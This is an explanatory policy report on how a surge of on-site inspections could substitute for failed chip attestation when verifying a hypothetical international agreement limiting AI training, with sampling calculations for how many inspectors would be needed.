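# Using intensified on-site inspection to replace a failed check on AI computing

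## What surge inspection is and when it would be needed

A surge inspection is a temporary, large increase in on-site inspections, which the parties to an agreement carry out because another way of checking compliance has failed. It could be part of a future international agreement on artificial intelligence, which could limit how states train and run the most powerful AI models. Such an agreement would probably rely on technical checks at data centres, the buildings that house AI chips (specialised processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run models). These checks sometimes fail, and the parties then need a substitute until they are repaired.

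Suppose two states have agreed to limit the size of AI training runs and have declared their large data centres to each other. The chips in these data centres produce attestations, which are signed statements by a chip or device about what it is, where it is or what it is running. Officials in each state check the other's statements from abroad, and for two years nothing looks wrong. Then a university team publishes a flaw that lets whoever operates a server produce false statements with valid signatures. The chipmaker promises a fix in a few months. Neither government has any evidence that the other cheated, but neither can prove that it kept to the limit itself.

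If attestation fails, the two parties could switch the machines off until it is fixed, at great cost to both. They could keep the machines running and rely on whatever other checks they have. Or they could send many more inspectors into each other's data centres. How sensible that last option is depends first on what they relied on attestation for.

### What each check contributes

Attestation already exists in commercial hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on recent Nvidia chips. When a protected program starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A distant party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. A server with Nvidia chips produces two of these signed fingerprints, one from the central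 processor and one from the AI chip, and the AI chip releases its session keys only after the whole chain has been verified. Attestation is part of a wider technology called confidential computing, which companies sell so that a customer can rent a machine without having to trust the firm that runs it. A foreign government that wants to know what is running in a data center it doesn't control has much the same problem.

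Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how attestation could fit together with other checks. They deal only with AI work on a large scale, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. To be confident that a state's large-scale work follows the rules, they argue, a verifier has to establish four things:

1. The declared models and their outputs really came from the process that the state declared.
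2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require, such as acceptable results on a safety test.
3. The known data centres are doing no undeclared work.
4. There are no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collections of chips, that the state could use for violations.

The paper identifies six layers. Each is a set of similar mechanisms, one for each of these four goals, so a complete layer could verify compliance by itself.

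| Layer | How it would work | Weakness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip, including attestation | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
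| Power meters and other analog sensors | Readings give an estimate of a site's total computing, and re-run samples of the declared work have to account for it | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected, non-public channel | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Questioning brings out inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
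| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence from human, cyber and signals sources | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to confirm |

Cryptographic records support several of the technical layers. An operator computes a short fingerprint of a model file or activity log and hands it over immediately. Any later change to the file would change the fingerprint, so the operator cannot swap in a more innocent version undetected. The fingerprint establishes what the record contained on a given date, but not whether it was true, and attestation is the obvious way to show that.

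On-site inspection is not one of the six. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* does include it, as human-led audits, alongside software mechanisms, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protection. The brief adds that audits need some access and trust. Inspectors can count chips, look at how a site is wired and confirm that a tap or meter is attached to the right machine. It makes sense to use "verification layer" a little more loosely than Baker and colleagues do, for any of several separate ways of checking compliance, including inspection.

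A system with several layers can lose one without disaster. Suppose three layers each have an 80% chance of catching a particular violation and fail independently. The chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. With only two layers, the chance rises to 4%, which is five times worse, but many governments could tolerate that for a few months.

An early agreement might have only one technical layer that anyone trusts, because Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers may also be less separate than they look. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that would attest to their own readings remotely. If the meters use the same signing technology as the chips, one flaw could discredit both. Baker and colleagues treat a regime as only as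 strong as its weakest goal, because a state that means to cheat will target whichever of the four goals has the lowest chance of detection. The seriousness of a broken layer therefore depends mostly on whether anything else covered the same goal.

### Three ways a layer can fail

A layer can stop reporting, for example because a monitoring device loses power, or because a manufacturer withdraws its chips' signing keys and the chips can no longer prove anything. The parties know when the gap began, so the evidence from before it is still valid and inspectors have to account only for the time since.

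A layer can also keep reporting after its reports have become forgeable. If a faulty software update makes forgery possible on 1 March, reports will keep arriving and look normal, but none sent from that date on can be relied on as evidence. This may be harder to handle diplomatically than a layer that stops reporting, because the host state (the state where an inspection takes place) can point to an unbroken run of valid signatures and ask why anyone needs to visit.

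The hardest case is a flaw that has existed for an unknown time. Every report is then open to doubt, possibly back to the day the operator installed the chips. Inspectors can observe what the machines do after they arrive, but a training run that ended months earlier may have left no evidence in the building, and someone could have carried the finished model out on a storage device. The two states in the example face this problem unless they can work out when the flaw first became usable and who could use it.

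### A documented failure, and why more are likely

Attestation has failed in practice. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers had extracted protected keys from Intel and AMD servers. In some cases these included the secret keys that sign attestation, taken from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The researchers also showed that such keys could defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, letting an attacker run AI workloads without the protection that attestation is supposed to guarantee. Two other attacks on the same family of technology had come out weeks earlier.

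AMD plans no fix for this attack because it did not design the product to resist physical attacks (AMD bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). That may be a reasonable limit for a cloud business, but under an international agreement the suspect is a government, which can have physical access to every server on its territory for as long as it likes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly considers the confidentiality these features offer unlikely to hold against all state-level capabilities.

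In a newer case, from November 2026, a team at ETH Zurich showed that an AMD server could issue signed reports describing a harmless piece of software while it ran a malicious one. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must already control the server, as a host state would. The flaw was also present in older firmware, and its age is unknown. The team tested a single processor model and considers two earlier generations potentially affected, so a treaty body could not have known that week how many sites had a problem. AMD's first firmware fix was dated 12 August, and the company planned to give server makers the platform update in December. Server makers then have to pass the update on, and operators have to install it. A verifier who relied on those machines would lack dependable attestation for more than three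 and a half months, counting only from the first fix.

Attestation can mislead even when every signature is genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A user could verify a legitimate server but end up connected to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. This matters for an AI agreement because a correct statement about a chip that could be anywhere is of little use to a verifier who needs to know about a chip in a particular hall.

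Failures of this kind will probably become more frequent. AI systems now find security flaws unaided, and they can search far more firmware and protocols than small teams of specialists ever could. Chipmakers can run the same searches and repair what they find, so the hardware may well become more secure over time. Until then, whenever someone discovers a flaw, others may already have known about it. A state has a reason to report flaws it finds in the other side's attestation but to keep quiet about flaws in its own.

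Chipmakers already disclose enough flaws to keep a treaty body busy deciding whether any of them undermines the agreement. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities in a single round of disclosures in November 2026. Some were critical flaws in the software for Intel's version of confidential computing, and some fixes were still pending or unavailable. It seems safer to plan for attestation to fail several times during an agreement than to assume that failures will be rare.

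### How a surge differs from other inspections

Arms control already has several kinds of inspection, and a surge differs somewhat from each. A routine inspection is a planned visit to a declared site, made without any accusation. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand of another. A special inspection is an extra visit that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear programmes, may seek when its ordinary information is not enough.

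A surge is closest in spirit to routine inspection because it involves no accusation. It responds to a broken device, and it would normally apply to both sides, since both rely on the device. In scale and urgency, it is more like the other two kinds of inspection, which states have been wary of using. This combination could cause trouble, because a government that receives ten times the usual number of foreign inspectors may find it hard to believe, or to explain at home, that nobody suspects it of anything.

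Many failures would not justify a surge. The parties can reasonably wait if the repair takes a week and the forbidden activity takes thousands of chips several months, or if network taps that everyone trusts provide the same evidence. A surge is justified when the repair will take months and nothing else gives good evidence on one of the four goals. It may also have to last longer than planned. Baker and colleagues point out that insecure chips may need replacing, and replacing the chips in a country's large data centres is a much bigger job than updating their software.

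### What states have agreed so far

As of December 2026, no public agreement between states limits AI training and provides a way to check the limit. The United States and China have more modest plans. After a September summit in Washington, they said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Under the plan for that dialogue, in Shenzhen, the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert line could be useful when someone discovers a flaw, but it gives neither side the right to send inspectors to the other's sites.

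US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention verification. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

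The White House and leading AI companies have signed a voluntary accord that includes independent audits, The Straits Times reported in September 2026 in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A foreign government also could not verify the accord's assurances for itself.

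Researchers in both countries are working on the missing part. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), by American, Chinese and other specialists, discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It concludes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert views on verification built into hardware ranged from expecting production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to thinking it impossible.

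Surge inspection is therefore a provision for an agreement that nobody has written yet, and it would cover the failure of technology that is still partly undeveloped. Access to a building, however extensive, may not replace the evidence the chips were supposed to provide. In the example of the two states, attestation covered every declared chip at once and measured the software running on it. Whether either government could treat a larger number of inspectors as a replacement would depend on what they could establish, and about how much of the past.

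## What the failed check did and which parts inspectors can replace

Researchers seem to disagree about how much an inspector can learn in a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal ways to verify an AI agreement are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for the missing technology. If so, a surge in inspections could replace broken attestation. But according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), a person in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without an array of tools. In that case, the two states in the example would learn little from a surge unless their inspectors had those tools.

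Both claims can be true because attestation does several jobs. It provides evidence of a chip's identity, location and software, and of its past activity if the chip keeps signed logs. Scher and Thiergart's strongest examples of substitution concern the number of chips, their location and their wiring, while the Oxford group is writing about computations. Scher is also one of many co-authors on the July 2025 report behind the Oxford post, Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance*.

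Harack and colleagues count it as an advantage that an inspector learns little about the workload, meaning the computing job that the chips are carrying out. Someone who walks into a data centre with only their own senses will notice the layout of the building, the stock of hardware and the connections between machines, which are roughly the things an inspector comes to check. Such a visit is very unlikely to reveal a serious secret, and the inspector's limited view of the workload is part of the reason a host state can allow it.

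Scher and Thiergart describe one form of access that reaches the computations, which is letting inspectors read the code. They present it as an example of a state making up for immature technology by granting more access. They estimate that it would take one to two years to set up, and the code could be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. They also warn that inspectors may find it hard to be sure that the code they are shown is the code that is running. Working attestation would help, because inspectors could compare a fingerprint of the code they are shown with the signed fingerprint from the chip. Once attestation has failed, the parties start to depend on code reading, but it is less convincing because inspectors can no longer make that comparison.

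### What inspectors can find out

The table covers six things a verifier may need to know, roughly from the easiest for an inspector to the hardest.

| Question | What a person can see unaided | What instruments and records add | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there, and where? | Servers and labels in the halls that inspectors enter | A registry to compare with; cameras and checks at the doors between visits | Chips at undeclared sites |
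| Are the machines on? | Unplugged cables, fan noise, heat | Power meters and thermal cameras | What a running machine is doing |
| What connects them? | Cables and switches | Measurements of traffic; detectors for radio signals | Small hidden transmitters |
| Has anyone altered the hardware? | Opened cases, broken seals, added devices | Photographs from earlier visits; laboratory tests on a few parts | Changes inside an advanced chip |
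| What is running now? | Almost nothing | Code review; power and traffic readings; re-running | Whether the code on show is the code in use |
| What ran last month? | Nothing | Fingerprints handed over at the time; stored data; re-running | Work that left no reliable record |

Inspectors can take over chip counting more completely than any other job. In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech scheme, states declare their data centres, count the AI chips in them and keep a registry of who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors then visit to check that a random sample of the expected chips is present. If visits are too rare to catch someone moving chips, cameras and joint checks at the exits can cover the time between visits. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible today, whereas secure location reports from the chips are at least two years away. A count can also expose a forged attestation.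 If a state has smuggled a chip out and is faking its location reports, an inspector who goes to the rack where it should be will find a gap or the wrong chip.

If the flaw has let someone copy the secret keys that identify individual chips, one chip can be passed off as another, and inspectors learn very little from checking the chips' identities electronically. Harack and colleagues mention a solution that needs no electronics, in which inspectors put glittery adhesive on each chip and photograph it. The random pattern of flecks would be hard to reproduce, and a later inspector could compare the chip with the photograph. This works only from the day someone applies the glitter. Parties that wait until attestation fails can label the chips they find, but cannot show that the same chips were there a month earlier.

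Inspecting declared sites also does little to find undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, since fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced chips. Tracking requires people at factories and good shipping records, and more inspectors at known data centres would not replace either.

Verifiers can fairly easily tell whether machines are on. AI chips need a lot of power and cooling, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could confirm that an entire site has shut down from its power use, provided the verifier also knows about any generators there. For individual servers, a camera or a visit is enough. Their example is a set of chips stacked on a table, which plainly cannot be training anything. A verifier can also check chips remotely by sending each one a coded message every few seconds and expecting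 a signed reply, but Harack and colleagues point out that AI chips often break down, so a missing reply is weak evidence of tampering. An inspector on site can resolve the ambiguity by looking at the chip.

### Why the wiring matters so much

Wiring is the most useful thing an inspector can check without seeing any code, because it limits what a group of chips can do together. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on different pieces of data and repeatedly exchange gradients, the corrections to the model computed from each piece. This takes enormous bandwidth. Answering users takes much less, because a small group of chips can hold the whole model and only text has to enter or leave the group.

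Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything else. A rough calculation shows that the slow links would hinder training across pods much more than serving users. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a pod has to send two bytes for each of them, or two terabytes in total, in every round of training. Over a link limited to one gigabit per second, one round would take about 4.4 hours to send, and 10,000 rounds would take about five years. If the same pod produced 100,000 fragments of text a second for users, at four bytes each, it would need only about three megabits per second.

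Inspectors can confirm that the slow links are the only ones, and cameras can show whether anyone rewires the pods afterwards. Scher and Thiergart think this could work with minor changes to existing technology, and estimate that it would take one to two years to put in place. These checks can establish that a pod could not have taken part efficiently in a large run, whatever it was doing, which is often all a limit on training requires. They can also cover past periods. If trustworthy cameras show that nobody touched the wiring for the last two months, the limit held for those two months, even if every attestation from that period is worthless.

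The method has clear weaknesses. A limit this strict could rule out legitimate services that produce images or video. The method also depends on how companies train models, and researchers are working on ways to train with less communication. If a new training technique cut the traffic a hundredfold, the five years in the calculation would shrink to less than three weeks. The parties could respond by lowering the limit, since text needs so little bandwidth, but they would have to notice the change first. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which states can spread training over many data centres with little loss of efficiency.

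Finding every connection is harder than tracing the visible cables. Harack and colleagues explain that the operator can prove a site has only the declared links only by showing that nothing else in the building can send a signal out. This gets harder as transmitters get smaller, and someone might bring one in with a small drone. An inspector can rule out a thick bundle of undeclared fibre with much more confidence than a device the size of a coin, and a large training run split between sites would probably need that much fibre.

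### Where looking stops helping

Inspectors can detect some kinds of tampering but are very unlikely to detect others. They can open a server, check its seals and compare its boards with photographs. In the 2025 attack on Intel and AMD servers, researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory. An inspector might find such a device if it were still there, but an attacker who has copied the key can remove the device and leave an ordinary server behind.

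Changes inside the chip are harder to detect. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. A laboratory could in theory photograph each layer and then strip it off to reach the next. But there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no changes in the destroyed chip would not show that a chip still in use is unchanged.

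Cankaya's mid-2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives the example of researchers who changed a circuit's behaviour by altering the distribution of chemical impurities in the silicon during manufacture. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would have had great difficulty finding the change.

Random checks still have some value if a state would have to alter thousands of chips to cheat, but much less if altering one device would compromise a whole cluster. Inspectors need to know which kind of cheating the flaw allows before they decide how many servers to open.

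The Oxford group's objection applies in full to the current workload. A rack training a forbidden model looks just like one answering customers' questions. Power readings give some information about what the chips are doing. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, the data centre's power use jumped instantly by tens of megawatts as large numbers of chips started or paused together. Scher and Thiergart think an operator could hide such jumps cheaply by adding servers to the job gradually. More generally, they suggest that a state could make training resemble ordinary use by running it about 20% less efficiently, a small loss for a government determined to cheat.

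The sources disagree on how well power readings identify workloads even when nobody is cheating. Scher and Thiergart cite earlier studies that classified workloads successfully. Harack and colleagues conclude that even fine-grained power data cannot yet identify workloads reliably, whether or not the operator tries to hide them. This disagreement matters less in a surge, because inspectors have to plan for an operator who is trying to deceive them.

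A better method combines a short period of deep access with lighter monitoring afterwards. An inspector reads the code for an approved workload, watches it run and records its pattern of power use and network traffic. The inspector then compares new readings with that pattern, and looks at the code again only if they differ or the operator changes the workload. This suits a surge quite well, since the most experienced inspectors could set up one site and move on to the next. But a pattern recorded from the wrong program is useless, so the method still depends on the inspector seeing the true code on the first day.

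Inspectors could perhaps deal with this by clearing the machine first. Cankaya describes a test in which the verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, then demands randomly chosen pieces of it within a short time. If the operator has kept anything else in memory, the random data will not all fit, and some answers will be late or wrong. Inspectors would have to disconnect the machine from its neighbours, or time the replies very precisely, so that it could not fetch the data from elsewhere. Clearing a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and clearing its storage drives would take hours. The inspectors could then watch the operator load an agreed program onto the empty machine. Experiments with this technique are at an early stage. The test establishes what the machine contains now but erases whatever was there before, so inspectors who want evidence about the past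 would need to collect it first.

### Re-running declared work

Inspectors cannot see what the computers did last month, so they need records of that work and a way to test them. The leading proposal is to repeat a small part of the declared work and check that it gives the declared result.

Suppose an operator declares a training run from October. It has kept the training data, the settings, the random numbers it started from and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages. The verifier chooses a segment at random, such as checkpoint 40 to checkpoint 41. A computer that both sides trust loads checkpoint 40, carries out the declared steps and compares the result with checkpoint 41. If they match, the declared steps do lead from one to the other. The verifier repeats this for a few more segments, which takes far less computing power than the original run.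 Only the verdict has to leave the trusted computer, so the host state need not hand over the model.

Getting a match is harder than it sounds, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips do an enormous number of such additions, and they group them differently depending on the hardware and software.

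Cankaya lists what an operator has to record so that someone else can reproduce the result exactly:

- the model of chip
- the exact version of the AI model
- the way the operator divided the work between chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests that the chips processed together at each step

A verifier with this information can add the numbers in their original order, even on a different type of chip. Otherwise, small mismatches will occur all the time, and inspectors will have trouble telling a rounding difference from a false record.

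Even if every sample matches, the verifier knows only that the declared work is genuine, not whether the chips did anything else. To estimate how much other work they could have done, the verifier subtracts the chip-hours used by confirmed work from the total available. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If confirmed work accounts for 6.5 million, the remaining 700,000 equal about 970 chips running all month. Whether that is tolerable depends on how large a violation the parties are worried about.

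Operators can also exaggerate how much computing a job needed. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a job that requires 10²⁵ operations may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator that claimed the higher figure but avoided the repetition could use a third of the claimed operations for something else.

### Why the records may be part of the problem

The more serious difficulty after a failure is that a successful re-run shows that the record is consistent, but not that the chips in the hall produced it. An operator could run a forbidden job on those chips and present the record of a permitted job run somewhere else or a year earlier. To connect the record to the chips, the verifier needs evidence collected while the chips were running. In one proposal that Scher and Thiergart describe, each chip occasionally takes a fingerprint of its memory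 and ideally signs it. The verifier later checks that the declared run would have produced those fingerprints. If the flaw lets the operator forge the signatures, the operator can supply fingerprints that match any record, and a successful re-run becomes much weaker evidence of what the chips did.

Like the attestations, fingerprints are still reliable if the operator handed them over before anyone could exploit the flaw. Later fingerprints are only a record of what the operator chose to claim at the time. If nobody knows how old the flaw is, all the fingerprints need support from another source.

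Forging a record still requires somebody to do computing work somewhere, because the record has to describe work that gives the right answers. Agreements can make forgery harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators start each run from random numbers that a verifier can reproduce, so that nobody can disguise one large run as a series of small ones. If the verifier also issued a new starting number on the day of each run, the operator could not pass off last year's run as this year's. The operator could still have done the work at a different site, which is another reason to count chips carefully.

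The best protection is a second set of fingerprints from different equipment. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce fingerprints. The chips can take them using their confidential computing features, which have failed in this example, or special network hardware can take fingerprints of the data that passes through it. Either way, a data centre in neutral territory later checks the operator's records against the fingerprints. Harack and colleagues think both methods could run in parallel, each relying on different secret keys. A re-run of last month's work can use the network devices' fingerprints instead, but only if the devices were already running then, because inspectors cannot produce those fingerprints afterwards.

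Somebody also has to build the trusted computer, which Scher and Thiergart estimate could take one to six years, partly because it may need new chips. They suggest that a less technical version, staffed by people who live on site and have little contact with the outside world, might be possible sooner if governments wanted it enough.

Cankaya gets around the problem by using ordinary AI chips for the heavy calculation and a small, very simple computer for the comparison. The AI chips receive the inputs but never the declared answer, so they can match it only by doing the work. This is encouraging for a surge, because chips with broken attestation could still re-run the work, provided they were in a sealed room that the host state's data could not leave.

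### When inspectors' tools have the same flaw

Inspectors will bring cameras, meters, electronic seals and laptops, which contain their own chips, firmware (the basic software built into a device) and cryptographic keys. Like remote power meters, these tools may sign their readings with the technology that has just failed. A tool can also share the problem less directly, for example because it came from the same supplier or includes the same code.

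If the inspectors' equipment might have the same flaw as the chips, giving the original team different tools would help more than sending more inspectors. Suppose a team with sound equipment has an 80% chance of catching a particular violation, but there is a 50% chance that its equipment has the flaw and would miss the violation entirely. The overall chance of detection is then 40%. Sending ten times as many people with the same equipment could not raise it above 50%.

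Cankaya's design for the trusted computer addresses this problem by using at least three separate systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. No result leaves the room unless they agree. The design fails if all the systems share a weakness, so they need independently sourced parts and should have little code or architecture in common. Harack and colleagues similarly recommend several streams of evidence with separate keys, because a cheat would then have to defeat all of them at once.

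Simple tools are safer. A photograph of glitter on a chip does not depend on the chip's keys, and ideally the camera would not either. Cankaya favours optical splitters, which are fused glass fibres that split the light from one cable into two. They contain no software, and either side can examine them under a microscope.

These simple tools mostly help with questions that inspectors could already answer fairly well, such as which chips are present and where the cables go. To check a workload, inspectors need complex equipment, which is the most likely to have something in common with the layer that failed. Before an agreement takes effect, the parties could list the chips, firmware, suppliers and keys in every tool that inspectors would use, and keep alternatives to the tools that share any of these with attestation. This would be much harder to do in the week after someone publishes a flaw.

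### Inspectors who are already there

A surge may not have to start from nothing, because technical layers need physical inspection even when they work. Cankaya's design shows this clearly. It is meant for rival states that do not trust each other's chips at all, and it uses devices that companies could add to existing data centres:

1. Network taps take fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a group of servers, and both sides store the fingerprints.
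2. The operator keeps the data itself, or keeps enough information to reproduce it.
3. The verifier later picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers on the site.
4. Those computers check the data against the fingerprints, re-run the work and test whether it followed the rules. If they agree, they release a very short result.

None of this works if the operator can run a second cable around the tap, so Cankaya treats physical security as a prerequisite. Guards or sensors must monitor the perimeter, the cabling of the taps, any suspicious radio or sound signals, and everyone who goes in or out, including which devices they touch. Inspectors also check random samples of the optical parts, sensors and seals. Some things remain untrusted however often people inspect them, including any processor that the party relying on it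 did not make and assemble at home.

An agreement like this would already have people at every large site who knew the building and had permission to be there. If attestation or some other layer failed, a surge could begin with them and their records of the cabling. Harack and colleagues also expect the work to need many inspectors in the early phase, when the parties first verify the hardware, and only occasional visits later. The early inspectors could serve as a reserve for a surge if the parties kept them on call.

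Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, both to protect secrets and because the system would screen millions of workloads a day. The permanent staff might therefore be a small group who watch doors and cables, and they could not take over that screening by hand. If they left their normal duties to help with the surge, they would weaken the taps that depend on them. The design is still a draft, which Cankaya published partly to find its flaws.

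Inspectors may help most with the workload question by installing instruments. If attestation failed at a site without network taps, they could connect taps, trace the cables to make sure nothing bypassed them, and guard the taps until the repair was complete. Harack and colleagues think the parties could design, build and deploy devices outside the chip in as little as several months. Repairs can take about as long. For the flaw that the ETH Zurich team found, AMD planned to give server makers the platform update more than three and a half months after its first firmware fix. A project that began after the failure might finish at about the same time as the repair, so the parties would need to build, test and store taps beforehand. Even then, the taps would record only what happened after inspectors connected them. For the weeks before that, inspectors would have to rely on whatever other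 records the operator had been keeping.

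## How many inspections would be enough

Inspectors can find out whether many chips in a data centre are missing or altered by checking a random sample. If many are, even a small sample will probably include one, and a single missing or altered chip is enough to start an investigation. Nuclear inspectors have sampled this way for decades, and their sampling rule gives a first estimate of how large a surge in inspections would have to be.

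### The sampling rule from nuclear inspection

Suppose a site has N chips, of which D are bad, and inspectors check n of them at random. Each bad chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and the chance that all D escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. The detection probability P, which is the chance that inspectors find at least one bad chip, is therefore 1 − (1 − n/N)^D. Rearranging this gives the number of checks:

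n = N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/D))

For a data centre with 100,000 chips and a 95% detection probability, the results are:

| Bad chips | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The number of checks needed depends much more on the share of bad chips than on the size of the site. If 1% are bad, inspectors need about 300 checks whether the site has 100,000 chips or a million.

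The formula gives slightly more checks than necessary, because each bad chip that inspectors miss takes up one of the unchecked places, which makes the next one slightly less likely to be missed. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, by Krieger and Burr, describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) formula as an approximation of the exact calculation.

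To use the rule, the parties must first decide how large a violation they want to catch. The IAEA starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that could be enough for one nuclear bomb. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training course, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. For low-enriched uranium the significant quantity is 75 kg, so a state would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies to obtain that much. Five random checks give a 50% chance of finding at least one dummy. The IAEA accepts 50% for this kind of fuel but wants 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a state could turn into a weapon sooner.

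For AI, the equivalent quantity is the number of chips that a forbidden training run needs, which depends on how long the state is willing to wait. Shavit (2023) calculated in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Finishing the same run in a month would take about 49,000. The calculation assumes that chips always work at full speed, which real chips don't, so a real run would need more of them. A state that waits longer can use fewer chips, but inspectors then have more time to find them.

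The rule also treats all items as equal. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, pointed out that this is often untrue of nuclear material. It is also untrue of AI chips, because a new chip can do the work of several old ones. Inspectors could therefore sample the newest chips separately and more heavily.

### Why sites matter more than chips

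A large training run needs fast links between its chips, so most of the bad chips would probably be at one site. Inspectors could check thousands of chips in other data centres and learn nothing about that site. If cheating is happening at one of 200 sites, D is 1 and the chance of finding it equals the share of sites that inspectors visit, so the formula gives 190 visits for a 95% chance.

The figure of 200 is close to what current data suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres with satellite images and permits, covered 99 AI sites in late November 2026. It counts neighbouring buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. Two months earlier, its list had 86 sites, which held about 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to its *AI data centers*. If the rest of that computing power were in sites of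 the same average size, there would be about 195 sites worldwide.

The true number is probably higher, because the sites missing from the list are likely to be smaller. Epoch also lists more than 500 clusters of AI chips, although some may share a site. No complete public list of data centres exists, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes, so the parties would have to depend on each other's declarations.

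The world had computing power equal to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Divided equally among 200 sites, that would be 100,000 H100s each, the size of the data centre in the table above. Real sites vary greatly in size. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had roughly 770,000 chips in July, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026), and Epoch most recently estimated its computing power at nearly 1.5 million H100s.

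Suppose every site did have 100,000 chips, and one site held all 1,000 bad chips. A random sample of the world's 20 million chips would have to include about 60,000 to give a 95% chance of finding a bad one. That is an average of about 300 chips per site, so sampling chips instead of sites would still require inspectors to visit almost every site. If inspectors sample both sites and the chips within them, with a 95% chance of visiting the right site and a 95% chance of finding a bad chip once there, their overall chance of finding one is only about 90%.

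### How many people that would take

Suppose each visit takes eight inspectors five days, including travel, or 40 inspector-days. The 190 visits then take 7,600 inspector-days. To finish in a month with 22 working days, the parties would need about 345 people if nobody were ever idle. But a team that stays together can finish only four visits in 22 days, so the parties would need 48 teams, or 384 people.

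The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the simpler method of dividing inspector-days by working days.

| Assumption | Visits | Inspector-days | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 200 sites, one cheating, 95% chance, one month | 190 | 7,600 | 345 |
| 99 sites, as on Epoch AI's list | 95 | 3,800 | 173 |
| 500 sites | 475 | 19,000 | 864 |
| Five sites cheating | 90 | 3,600 | 164 |
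| 50% chance of visiting the cheating site | 100 | 4,000 | 182 |
| Four inspectors for three days | 190 | 2,280 | 104 |
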